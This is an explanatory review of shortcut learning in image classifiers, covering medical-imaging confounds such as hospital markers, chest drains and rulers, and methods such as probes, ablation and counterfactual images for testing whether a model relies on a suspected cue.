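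Neither study found these traces by comparing units, and such a comparison might well miss them. Suppose two class outputs behave alike because their images have the same JPEG quality. The pair could get a high contrast score, but a reviewer looking at the top images would see nothing that explains it. A sparse feature for JPEG quality would likewise seem to have no clear meaning.

### Do more accurate networks use fewer shortcuts?

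Bykov and colleagues' comparison of 78 ImageNet networks seems to suggest so. They measured how far the Extreme-Activation distances *d<sub>ij</sub>* between a network's class outputs deviate from the ideal of 0.707:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\left(d_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2}$$

The deviation tended to be smaller in networks with higher top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

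Higher accuracy itself explains part of this trend, because a network that tells huskies from malamutes more reliably will come closer to the ideal even if it relies on watermarks and anglers as much as before. The deviation also misses any shortcut that affects only one class output. Because it squares the differences, it doesn't distinguish two outputs that suppress each other from two that respond to a shared cue.

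In direct tests of shortcuts, more accurate networks don't always rely on them less. On Spurious ImageNet, more accurate networks generally score higher, but among those without pre-training, ConvNeXt-L is 3.7 percentage points more accurate than ViT-B and scores lower (0.803 against 0.850). ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the watermark lowers the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 26.7 points and that of ViT-B/32 by 8.7. The effect of pre-training can also depend on the cue. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k made networks less dependent on feeders and leaves, but Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on it were more sensitive to JPEG and camera traces than those trained on the usual 1,000 classes.

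## Which shortcuts occur in medical imaging, and can comparing units find them?

Shortcuts in medical imaging mostly come from how hospitals take images and treat patients. A network can predict a diagnosis from the metal letter a technician puts in the corner of an X-ray, a tube a surgeon has inserted, or a ruler a dermatologist has laid beside a mole. Researchers found the best-known cases by testing models at other hospitals, reviewing errors and studying heatmaps, and hardly ever by comparing units.

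### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

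A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the images without pneumonia come from NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861 without using the X-rays.

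To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital, and one trained to do so correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. These tokens differ between hospitals, but covering them probably wouldn't hide the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided the network's last layer into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them could each identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This somewhat overstates how widespread the evidence is, because each region also receives information from neighbouring parts of the image.

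The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network made no errors in distinguishing portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

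To test whether unequal disease rates cause the shortcut, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospital systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
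| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals the network was trained on, the better it did on those hospitals. Because the researchers controlled the rates, this is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the disease. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest results there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

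### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it isn't, so a network that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs will miss the patients who most need help.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this shortcut by reviewing a network's errors. The network was trained on ChestX-ray14, the public release of the NIH images, which has labels for 14 findings. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

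The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall score matched published results for this type of network, but the network performed much worse on untreated patients. The gap could also have causes other than reliance on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected better results on images with drains partly because those images are labeled more accurately, and untreated pneumothoraces may also be smaller. Adding a drain to an X-ray, or removing one, would distinguish between these explanations.

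They also tried to find the shortcut automatically, using a method close to comparing units. They clustered the pneumothorax images by the activity of the network's last hidden layer and looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. Nobody had to label the drains, although someone would still have had to look at the images to see what distinguished the clusters.

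The same method worked less well on MURA, a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. Images with metal hardware made up 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would have had little chance of noticing the difference. The method also needs counterexamples, such as pneumothoraces without drains, because it looks for differences in error rates.

### Different sources for sick and healthy patients

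Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained detectors by combining images of infected patients from one source with images of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector, using 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites as positive cases and images from ChestX-ray14 as negative cases. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on a second dataset from Spain.

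A network trained on the second dataset also did well on images from its own sources and poorly on the first dataset, even though the second dataset seemed less likely to contain shortcuts because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region. The positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, at different times, which may have been enough to tell them apart. Simpler networks had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't explain it. Counting only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease according to a radiologist didn't help either.

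Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's log odds fell by 5.63. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds far more than most random patches did.

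These edits test the network directly, and the random patches show that an arbitrary edit would not have had the same effect. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well in the new dataset as in the old one. If such a cue is correlated with the disease at two hospitals, a shortcut learned at the first will keep working at the second, and testing there won't reveal it.

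*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to search COVID-19 datasets for particular cues using "detectives", networks that are each trained to recognise one cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective's output separates positive from negative patients better than chance, the dataset contains a correlation that a diagnostic network could use. The detectives found correlations with sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, supplied the positive images in the Spanish dataset. A dataset can therefore pass a test for two cues and still supply images that lead to a shortcut when combined with images from elsewhere.

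As with the comparisons of sparse features that need labels for the cue, someone has to suspect sharpness before training a detective for it.

### Rulers and ink beside skin lesions

Dermatologists measure the moles that worry them, so photographs of melanoma are more likely to include a ruler. *CAMEO* (2026) lists rulers among the cues that skin classifiers learn from standard datasets. It also lists the colour of the healthy skin around a lesion, which becomes a cue if photographs of one diagnosis show light skin more often than photographs of another. Tests on similar data don't reveal these shortcuts, but the shortcuts make accuracy differ between skin tones, devices and clinics.

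Doctors also draw on the skin around a lesion before surgery. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) cites an experiment in which a network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when ink marks were next to them, which would cause more false alarms. A ruler or an ink mark may reflect a doctor's suspicion, so a classifier that uses it is partly repeating a doctor's judgment and may do worse on patients no doctor has examined.

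The work that comes closest to finding medical shortcuts by comparing units with meanings is also on skin cancer. Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish melanoma from other lesions on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. As with the "ox" class in ImageNet, they compared what each unit responds to with a list of legitimate concepts. Doctors already have such a list for melanoma, the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time). They found units that respond to scale bars, plasters and red skin, none of which the rule includes.

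A doctor has to review the results because a feature such as red skin may be an irrelevant property of the patient's skin or a sign of inflammation that matters for the diagnosis. A short rule for spotting melanoma leaves out redness, but that doesn't prove redness is irrelevant.

### Do current models still have these shortcuts?

The chest X-ray studies above tested networks of a type introduced in 2017. Direct measurements on recent models are scarcer, but the conditions that produced the shortcuts remain. CAMEO (2026) still describes shortcut learning as routine in skin classifiers. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) describes how people outlined the ink marks in ISIC 2019 by hand, whether on skin, hair or the lesion. These outlines can be used to remove the marks or to check whether a classifier responds to them, but they don't show that any particular classifier does.

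Newer medical systems often combine an image network with a language model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such systems can have good average accuracy and still fail on particular diagnoses. ChestX-ray14 also labels images taken after treatment as positive for pneumothorax, so the researchers repeated their main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, to check whether the labels had caused the failures. ChestX-ray14 therefore still complicates evaluation, but the failures may not come from drains or any other shortcut.

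In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways of correcting classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong, conditions common in medicine. Many of the methods need labels for the cue, which hospitals seldom have. An automatic alternative that groups heatmaps had trouble with complex cues and very small groups. They also found that when few validation images have a cue that disagrees with the class label, it is hard to tell which correction works best.

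### Why the comparison is harder in medicine

Contrast scores are useful only with many classes, but medical classifiers have few. A melanoma classifier has one pair of classes, and the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14 form only 91 pairs. A chest drain may also affect only the pneumothorax output, and contrast scores can't detect a cue that affects a single class.

A second difficulty is that patients often have several findings at once. A failing heart can cause an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, so a network's outputs for these three findings should rise together. But a hospital marker can have the same effect. In the data used by Zech and colleagues, 33.7% of Mount Sinai images showed an enlarged heart and 16.9% showed fluid in the lungs (oedema), compared with 2.5% and 2.1% of NIH images. Even if the two findings were unrelated within each hospital, they would occur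 together in the combined data more than twice as often as expected from their overall frequencies. A network that recognised the hospital could raise both outputs for every Mount Sinai patient, and a small functional distance between the outputs wouldn't show whether heart failure or the hospital marker was the cause. Computing the distances separately for each hospital would help, but this requires a record of where each image came from.

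Semantic distance is also harder to define. WordNet covers everyday objects in detail, but it wasn't designed to organise what radiologists see. Medical classifications tend to group diseases by organ or cause, but diseases with different causes can look alike. Pneumonia and heart failure can both make parts of the lungs appear white, for example. A contrast score based on cause would flag many such pairs, just as WordNet leads to false alarms for snow leopards and crossword puzzles.

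Using a model such as CLIP instead of a taxonomy also has problems. *SketchXplain* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers with sketches, leaves out CLIP scores for skin lesions because CLIP was not trained on medical images and its measurements on them are unreliable. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. But radiology reports often mention drains and pneumothoraces together, so a model trained on these reports would probably place the two close together. A drain would then look like a legitimate part of the diagnosis.

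Treatments pose a more basic difficulty because they are related to the disease. A drain is good evidence that a patient has or had a pneumothorax. It would be a useful cue for counting past cases in an archive, but a dangerous one for finding untreated patients. Neither the images nor the meanings of the words show which use the developer intends.

Some medical cues are also hard to recognise in top-activating images. A radiologist can recognise a drain, but a programmer might not. Even a specialist may not be able to see the effects of one hospital's image processing in a unit's top images, as with JPEG compression in photographs. Written markers are easier to spot. Bykov and colleagues used DORA to find text detectors, which stayed sensitive to text after retraining on X-rays.

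### Scoring sparse features with a language model

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, replaced the taxonomy with a language model's judgment of individual sparse features. Their images came from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. To make the drain shortcut as strong as possible, they selected 1,152 training images, of which 576 showed both a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and a drain and 576 showed neither. A network can therefore predict the labels in this set equally well from the collapsed lung or the drain.

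The classifier was a single linear layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network that the researchers left unchanged. They searched for the shortcut as follows.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activity, with 64 features active at a time.
2. They compared each feature's highest value on images with and without a pneumothorax, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes.
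3. For each of these features, they gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas highlighted. The language model scored the feature from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a shortcut).
4. They kept the features that scored at least 8.

The second step can't distinguish a feature that responds to drains from one that responds to the edge of a collapsed lung, just as a difference in means can't separate water from webbed feet in Waterbirds. Only the third step can tell them apart, because it uses what the images show.

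The researchers ran this step with two prompts. The first revealed the answer. In it, they told the language model that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, and they asked for a separate score for tubes, which they used to select features. The second prompt never mentioned drains. In it, they asked for any cue that isn't itself evidence of pneumothorax, but their examples included medical devices and hardware.

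| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Names chest drains | Yes | No |
| Mentions medical devices | Yes | Yes |
| Features kept | 24 | 38 |
| Features kept under both prompts | 18 | 18 |

The second prompt is the better test of discovery. The features the language model selected in response include one for drains, one for the electrodes used to record heartbeats, one for printed text and side markers, and one for the image border. The hint about devices made the task easier. The model's training text also presumably included discussions of the drain shortcut, which has been well known since 2019, so a shortcut that nobody has written about would be a harder test.

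### Training the classifier to ignore the shortcut

The selected features can't simply be deleted from the classifier, which uses RAD-DINO's 768 numbers per image and not the sparse features. Fel and colleagues therefore looked for the direction in which these numbers change when a drain is present. They took another 600 X-rays and scored each by how strongly it activated the selected features. Among the pneumothorax images, they paired the 40% with the highest scores with the 40% with the lowest, and they did the same for the other images. The average difference within the 240 pairs gives a direction *v*, scaled to length 1. If *w* is the list of the classifier's weights, the simplest version of their method minimises

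$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

The product *w* · *v* is how much the output rises for one step along *v*. Suppose each image is represented by only two numbers, *v* is (0.8, 0.6) and the weights are (3, 1). One step towards "drain" raises the output by 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, and the penalty is 9λ. With weights of (3, −4), the same step changes the output by 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so there is no penalty. The classifier can still use information in other directions, and RAD-DINO continues to encode the drain.

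A drain can enter from either side and lie at different angles, so a single direction may not capture it. Fel and colleagues got better results when they penalised eight directions at once, adding the directions in which the paired images differed most. To check the eight, they computed the drain direction from actual drain labels and measured how much of it these directions covered. The eight covered 0.98 out of 1 for both prompts, which is good evidence that the method located the drain, because eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically cover about 0.10.

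The test set had four groups, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, which is worse than guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 56.0% when trained on data in which drain and disease were unrelated. Several of the classifiers trained with the penalty matched or exceeded that figure, and the two prompts gave similar results. Older methods that remove a direction from the activity also came close to 56.0%, so the improvement depends more on finding the right directions than on this penalty.

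### How much the drain experiment can establish

Each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The difference between ordinary training (33.3%) and balanced training (56.0%) amounts to fewer than six patients. At an accuracy of 56%, sampling 25 patients gives a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging the figures over three training runs doesn't reduce this error, because the patients were the same in each run. The results support the claim that the penalty helps, but not that it works better than balanced data.

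The validation set was just as small. Fel and colleagues used it to choose the penalty's strength and the number of directions, and Delzer and Bender found such choices unreliable when the validation set is small. Even the balanced classifier got only 14 of 25 patients right in its worst group. Matching it means that the penalty removed much of the shortcut's effect, but the penalized classifier would still be far too inaccurate to diagnose patients.

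Although the search was automatic, the method also depended on drain labels. The language model saw none, but the researchers used them to select the 600 images, 150 for each combination of drain and disease. The method compares pneumothorax images that strongly activate the selected features with others that don't, and the original training set has no drain-free pneumothorax images for that comparison. The researchers also used drain labels to calculate worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A hospital that had never thought of drains could get the list of suspicious features in the same way, but it would not have the balanced images or the validation groups.

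The test groups cover only the drain. The second prompt also flagged electrodes, printed text and image borders, and the classifier may have relied on any of these too. Measuring that would require X-rays in which those cues and the disease occur separately.

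## How can one test whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut?

A high contrast score or a suspicious weight only identifies a cue to test. The test needs images, or internal activity, in which the cue changes and as little else as possible does. The table lists the usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Test | What a positive result supports | Typical error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
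| Inspecting top-activating images | The cue is worth testing | The images share several things, and the reviewer picks the wrong one | Images in which those things occur separately |
| Adding the cue | The cue can push answers towards a class | The pasted object hides part of the original picture | An irrelevant object of the same size in the same place |
| Removing or masking the cue | The answer depended on the cue in that picture | The mask makes the picture unlike anything in training | A mask of the same size elsewhere |
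| Ablating the unit | The answer depended on something the unit carries | The unit has other functions, which the ablation damages | Random units that are equally active |
| Generating counterfactual images | Changing the cue is one way to change the answer | The image generator can't draw the cue, or changes other things too | Random changes of the same size |
| Measuring accuracy where cue and label disagree | The model makes mistakes when the cue is misleading | These pictures are harder for other reasons | Matched images that differ only in the cue |

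Accuracy comes last because it measures actual mistakes. Edited pictures often give better evidence of what caused those mistakes, so the most convincing studies use both.

### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a cue from a network's hidden activity. It tests whether the network encodes the cue, while an edited picture tests whether the network relies on it. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

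| | Changing only the cue changes the answer | Changing only the cue doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe detects the cue** | Encoded and relied on | Encoded but not relied on |
| **Probe doesn't detect the cue** | Relied on in a form the probe can't read, or the edit changed something else | No sign of either |

Suppose researchers paste 100 landbirds onto land and then onto water, and a probe classifies the background correctly in 190 of the 200 pictures. The network classifies 2 of the birds as waterbirds when they are on land and 30 when they are on water. Only the background differs, so it caused the increase and belongs in the top left cell. The researchers then retrain the last layer on balanced images, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. The probe still gets 190 right, because the layers it takes as input haven't changed. If the network now classifies 4 birds as waterbirds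 on land and 5 on water, the background belongs in the top right cell.

Probes can themselves follow the wrong cue. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activity of a ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it for each. For each kind of object, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a new probe to separate these from other images without the object. The new probes never saw their object in training, but they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

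The normal and the new probes also had similar weights, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. An image they generated to match the probe for cars showed road and vegetation. The 74% probably overstates the problem somewhat, since a picture that fools a horse probe may show a cow, and the probe may be responding to the cow's legs and coat rather than the scenery. But a probe's accuracy clearly can't establish which cue it detects. If every patient with a chest drain in the training data also has a collapsed lung, a probe trained to detect drains could be detecting collapsed lungs instead.

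One precaution is to train the probe within a single class, so that it can't rely on the class label. Another is to train it on outlines of the object. In the same ResNet50, probes trained to match outlines responded less to the background.

### Adding the cue

The images that most activate a unit rarely isolate a suspected cue, because the cue tends to appear with related objects, such as an angler with water or a child with a chair. Adding the cue to other images isolates it if the edit changes nothing else. In the "rocking chair" test, the pasted child also covered part of the scene, so the test did not fully isolate the child's effect.

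A drop in accuracy when a suspected cue is added to images isn't enough to show that a model relies on it, because an irrelevant mark can also lower accuracy. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added patterns to the test images of networks trained without them, and accuracy fell, most clearly for the strongest patterns. The predictions must also shift towards the class that the cue accompanied in training, and by more than they do with an irrelevant mark. Suppose that drawing a drain on X-rays raises the average predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.30, and drawing a random line of the same length and brightness raises it by 0.12. The effect specific to the drain is the difference, 0.18. DeGrave and colleagues used a control of this kind when they swapped random patches between X-rays.

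The result also depends on which pictures receive the cue. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained small networks to recognise dogs, ships and automobiles. They put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog pictures and varied the share in 17 steps from none to all. As the share rose, the networks soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. The networks could still recognise those dogs by their appearance, but they had seen no ships with a square in training. Adding the cue to another class can therefore expose a shortcut at a much lower share of marked training pictures than removing it from its own class.

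### Removing the cue

The usual way to remove a cue is to cover it with grey, black or a blur. But a photograph with a grey rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the rectangle.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can remove part of a picture without putting anything in its place. These networks cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a *token*, and can process any number of tokens. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to 0.82 when they remove a token, that token's influence is 0.08. They divide the largest influence outside the box that annotators drew around the object by the largest influence inside it. With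 0.08 outside and 0.05 inside, the score is 1.6, and any score above 1 suggests that the network relies on something other than the object. A second score uses the average influence instead of the largest.

One comparison used three networks with the same architecture and 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The first score averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. The training method therefore affects how much a network uses what lies outside the box, even when the architecture and the answers are the same. Some of the highest scores came from watermarks. In a test on mammograms, high scores came from tissue outside the breast area.

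The score is more useful for finding pictures to inspect than for measuring reliance. "Ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the highest averages among the correctly classified pictures, and such objects may fill only a single token. For the network trained on labels, the average was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Some of this difference probably arises because the largest of 180 values tends to exceed the largest of 16, even if location makes no difference. The boxes can also be wrong. In the class "rapeseed", the box covers a few plants in one picture and the whole field in another.

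Removing one token at a time is also a poor test for cues that are spread across a picture. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an NIH X-ray could each be used to identify its source, so removing one would leave many others. Removing all the tokens outside the object at once would be a better test of whether a model relies on the background.

### Ablating the unit

Edited pictures can show that a network responds to a watermark, but not that the unit flagged in a search is responsible. Ablating the unit tests whether it is. A weak effect doesn't rule the unit out, because the layer may have other, nearly identical watermark detectors that compensate for its loss. A strong effect may come from something else the unit represents. For example, a snow unit may also respond to dogs.

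Many methods ablate a direction in the layer's activity instead of a single unit, with the same risk. Delzer and Bender describe a method that replaces the activity *a* of a layer with

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v + (z\cdot v)\,v$$

where *v* is the direction of the cue, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average activity on images without the cue. This gives every image the same amount of the cue. Suppose that *z* · *v* is 0, the cue's direction is (1, 0), and the feature that the network should use has the direction (0.6, 0.8). An image with this feature and no cue has the activity (0.6, 0.8), which the formula changes to (0, 0.8). The strength of the useful feature falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, though the image never contained the cue. The feature survives intact only if the two directions are at right angles.

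The method also removes a feature for all classes at once. Text may be a shortcut for "carton" but valid evidence for "book jacket", and removing it will affect both.

The control is to ablate random units that are about as active as the suspected one. Most sparse features are inactive for any given picture, so ablating an arbitrary set of them will do almost nothing, and the effect of any other ablation will look large by comparison. The concept-circuit ablation used random features that were active, so its comparison was informative.

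### Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual image* is a copy of a picture with a small, meaningful change that flips the classifier's answer. The program uses the classifier's own sensitivities to find the change, so nobody has to name the cue in advance. Delzer and Bender show this with a classifier for smiling, trained on portraits with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. One counterfactual changed the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering the mouth. Another did so by making the watermark bolder and leaving the mouth alone, which showed that the classifier relied on the watermark.

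The change has to be one that could occur in a real picture. Otherwise the program may find a faint pixel pattern that changes the model's answer but means nothing to a person. Most methods prevent this by allowing only changes that an image generator can produce.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, show such images to other classifiers as well. Their method uses an autoencoder, here a network that compresses a picture into a code *z* and redraws the picture from it. If *D* is the part that redraws and *f<sub>b</sub>* is the classifier under test, the altered code is

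$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

This moves the code in the direction that lowers the classifier's output fastest. The program increases λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. Let *x* be the original picture and *x*′ the altered one, both redrawn from their codes. The program gives the two pictures to a different classifier *f*<sub>1</sub> and calculates the *relative change*:

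$$\frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

If the output for "smiling" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and the output for "mouth slightly open" falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the relative change is −0.30 / −0.60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the edit didn't affect the other classifier, and a negative value means its output rose.

Counterfactual alignment is another way to compare units, since each classifier here gives one number per image. Pearson correlation measures whether two outputs tend to be high on the same images, while counterfactual alignment tests whether editing an image to lower one output also lowers the other. Cohen and colleagues examined 40 classifiers for facial attributes, which differ only in the weights of the last layer. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated, both in the training labels and in the outputs, but their alignment is low, so the classifiers seem to use different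 features. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated but have high alignment. A search based on correlation would wrongly flag the first pair and miss the second.

One test of the method used a deliberately faulty classifier, made by adding 0.3 times the output for "arched eyebrows" to the output for "smiling", so the shortcut was known in advance. On one portrait, the relative change of "arched eyebrows" was 0.01 for the original smiling classifier and 0.97 for the faulty one, and the altered picture had visibly different eyebrows. Eyebrows accounted for 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the fall in the faulty classifier's output, and the smile accounted for the rest. Relative change measures how strongly the eyebrow classifier reacts, not how much the faulty classifier depends on eyebrows.

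The Waterbirds test measures how closely classifiers trained to detect water and land align with three "waterbird" classifiers. The AUC in the last column is measured on test images in which the bird and background don't match.

| Training of the "waterbird" classifier | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Extra weight on groups with high error | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
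| Extra weight on images it first got wrong | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The classifier least aligned with the background is the most accurate, and the one most aligned with it is the least accurate. This pattern is encouraging, but it comes from only three classifiers. The size of the score is harder to interpret. In CelebA, the relative change between "blond hair" and "male" was only −0.052 with ordinary training and 0.025 after training that gave extra weight to groups with high error, but the AUC rose from 0.91 to 0.95.

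Two classifiers can also align because they share a shortcut. Cohen and colleagues give the example of detectors for cows and chickens that both give lower outputs when they detect a beach. Replacing a farm with a beach would lower both outputs, though neither detector responds to the other's animal. The method can also miss a shortcut. If a cow detector responds only to the beach and a beach detector only to the cow, editing the beach changes only the cow detector's output, and the relative change is 0. The background classifiers for Waterbirds may have a milder form of this problem, because they learned from Waterbirds pictures and so may respond partly to the birds. The autoencoder was also poor at redrawing birds, and the method can't reveal a cue that its autoencoder can't change.

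### When the cue is missing from the failing image

The most direct evidence of harm comes from pictures in which the cue and the label disagree, as in *Spurious ImageNet*. The Waterbirds classifier in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* predicts "waterbird" 63.9% of the time on water backgrounds and 39.7% on land, averaged over the two kinds of bird. The background therefore shifts the rate by about 24 percentage points, while the kind of bird shifts it by about 72. Using both comparisons prevents a general tendency to predict "waterbird" from being mistaken for reliance on the background.

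In real pictures, the groups may also differ in other ways, such as how far a lung has collapsed. Chance can also affect the results when the groups are small, as in the chest-drain experiment.

A model can also fail because its cue is absent, which makes the failure hard to explain from the picture itself. Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of the sheep pictures used to train a sheep-or-cow classifier and left the test pictures unchanged. The network often misclassified the test sheep as cows. For one of them, a heatmap couldn't highlight the missing square and highlighted the sheep instead, which would suggest that the network had used the right part of the picture but still got the answer wrong.

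They found the square by looking at the training pictures instead. They calculated how a training step on each picture would change the network's weights, and compared this with the change that the misclassified sheep would produce. The most influential pictures were of sheep with the square. They then worked out which pixels were responsible for the influence, and these were mostly in the square.

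In a general test of such pixel rankings, the model was trained for one more step on a training picture with only its highest-ranked 10% of pixels kept. This reduced the error on the related test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when a random 10% were kept. The advantage over random pixels remained statistically significant when up to 60% of the pixels were kept.

The same difficulty affects searches that use units. A unit that detects the red square is inactive on the misclassified sheep, so it won't be among the most active units for that picture. It would stand out only in a comparison with sheep that the network classifies correctly.

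### Do detection methods work when nobody knows the cue?

To test a detection method, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts by giving the training images of one class a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

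One can test whether a network has learned a suspected shortcut by adding the artefact to images that the network assigns to other classes and counting how many switch to the artefact's class. In one study that tested three artefacts this way, networks with more than 85% switching counted as having the shortcut, and those with less than 10% for all three artefacts counted as normal.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

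| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged image, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, with an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the image had a tag, the shortcut network's heatmaps highlighted it. But the normal network's heatmaps also highlighted it considerably, which would be a false alarm. Some of these false alarms may reflect a real effect. Yang and colleagues found that networks react to patterns that were absent from their training data, and a tag can change a network's output without changing its answer.

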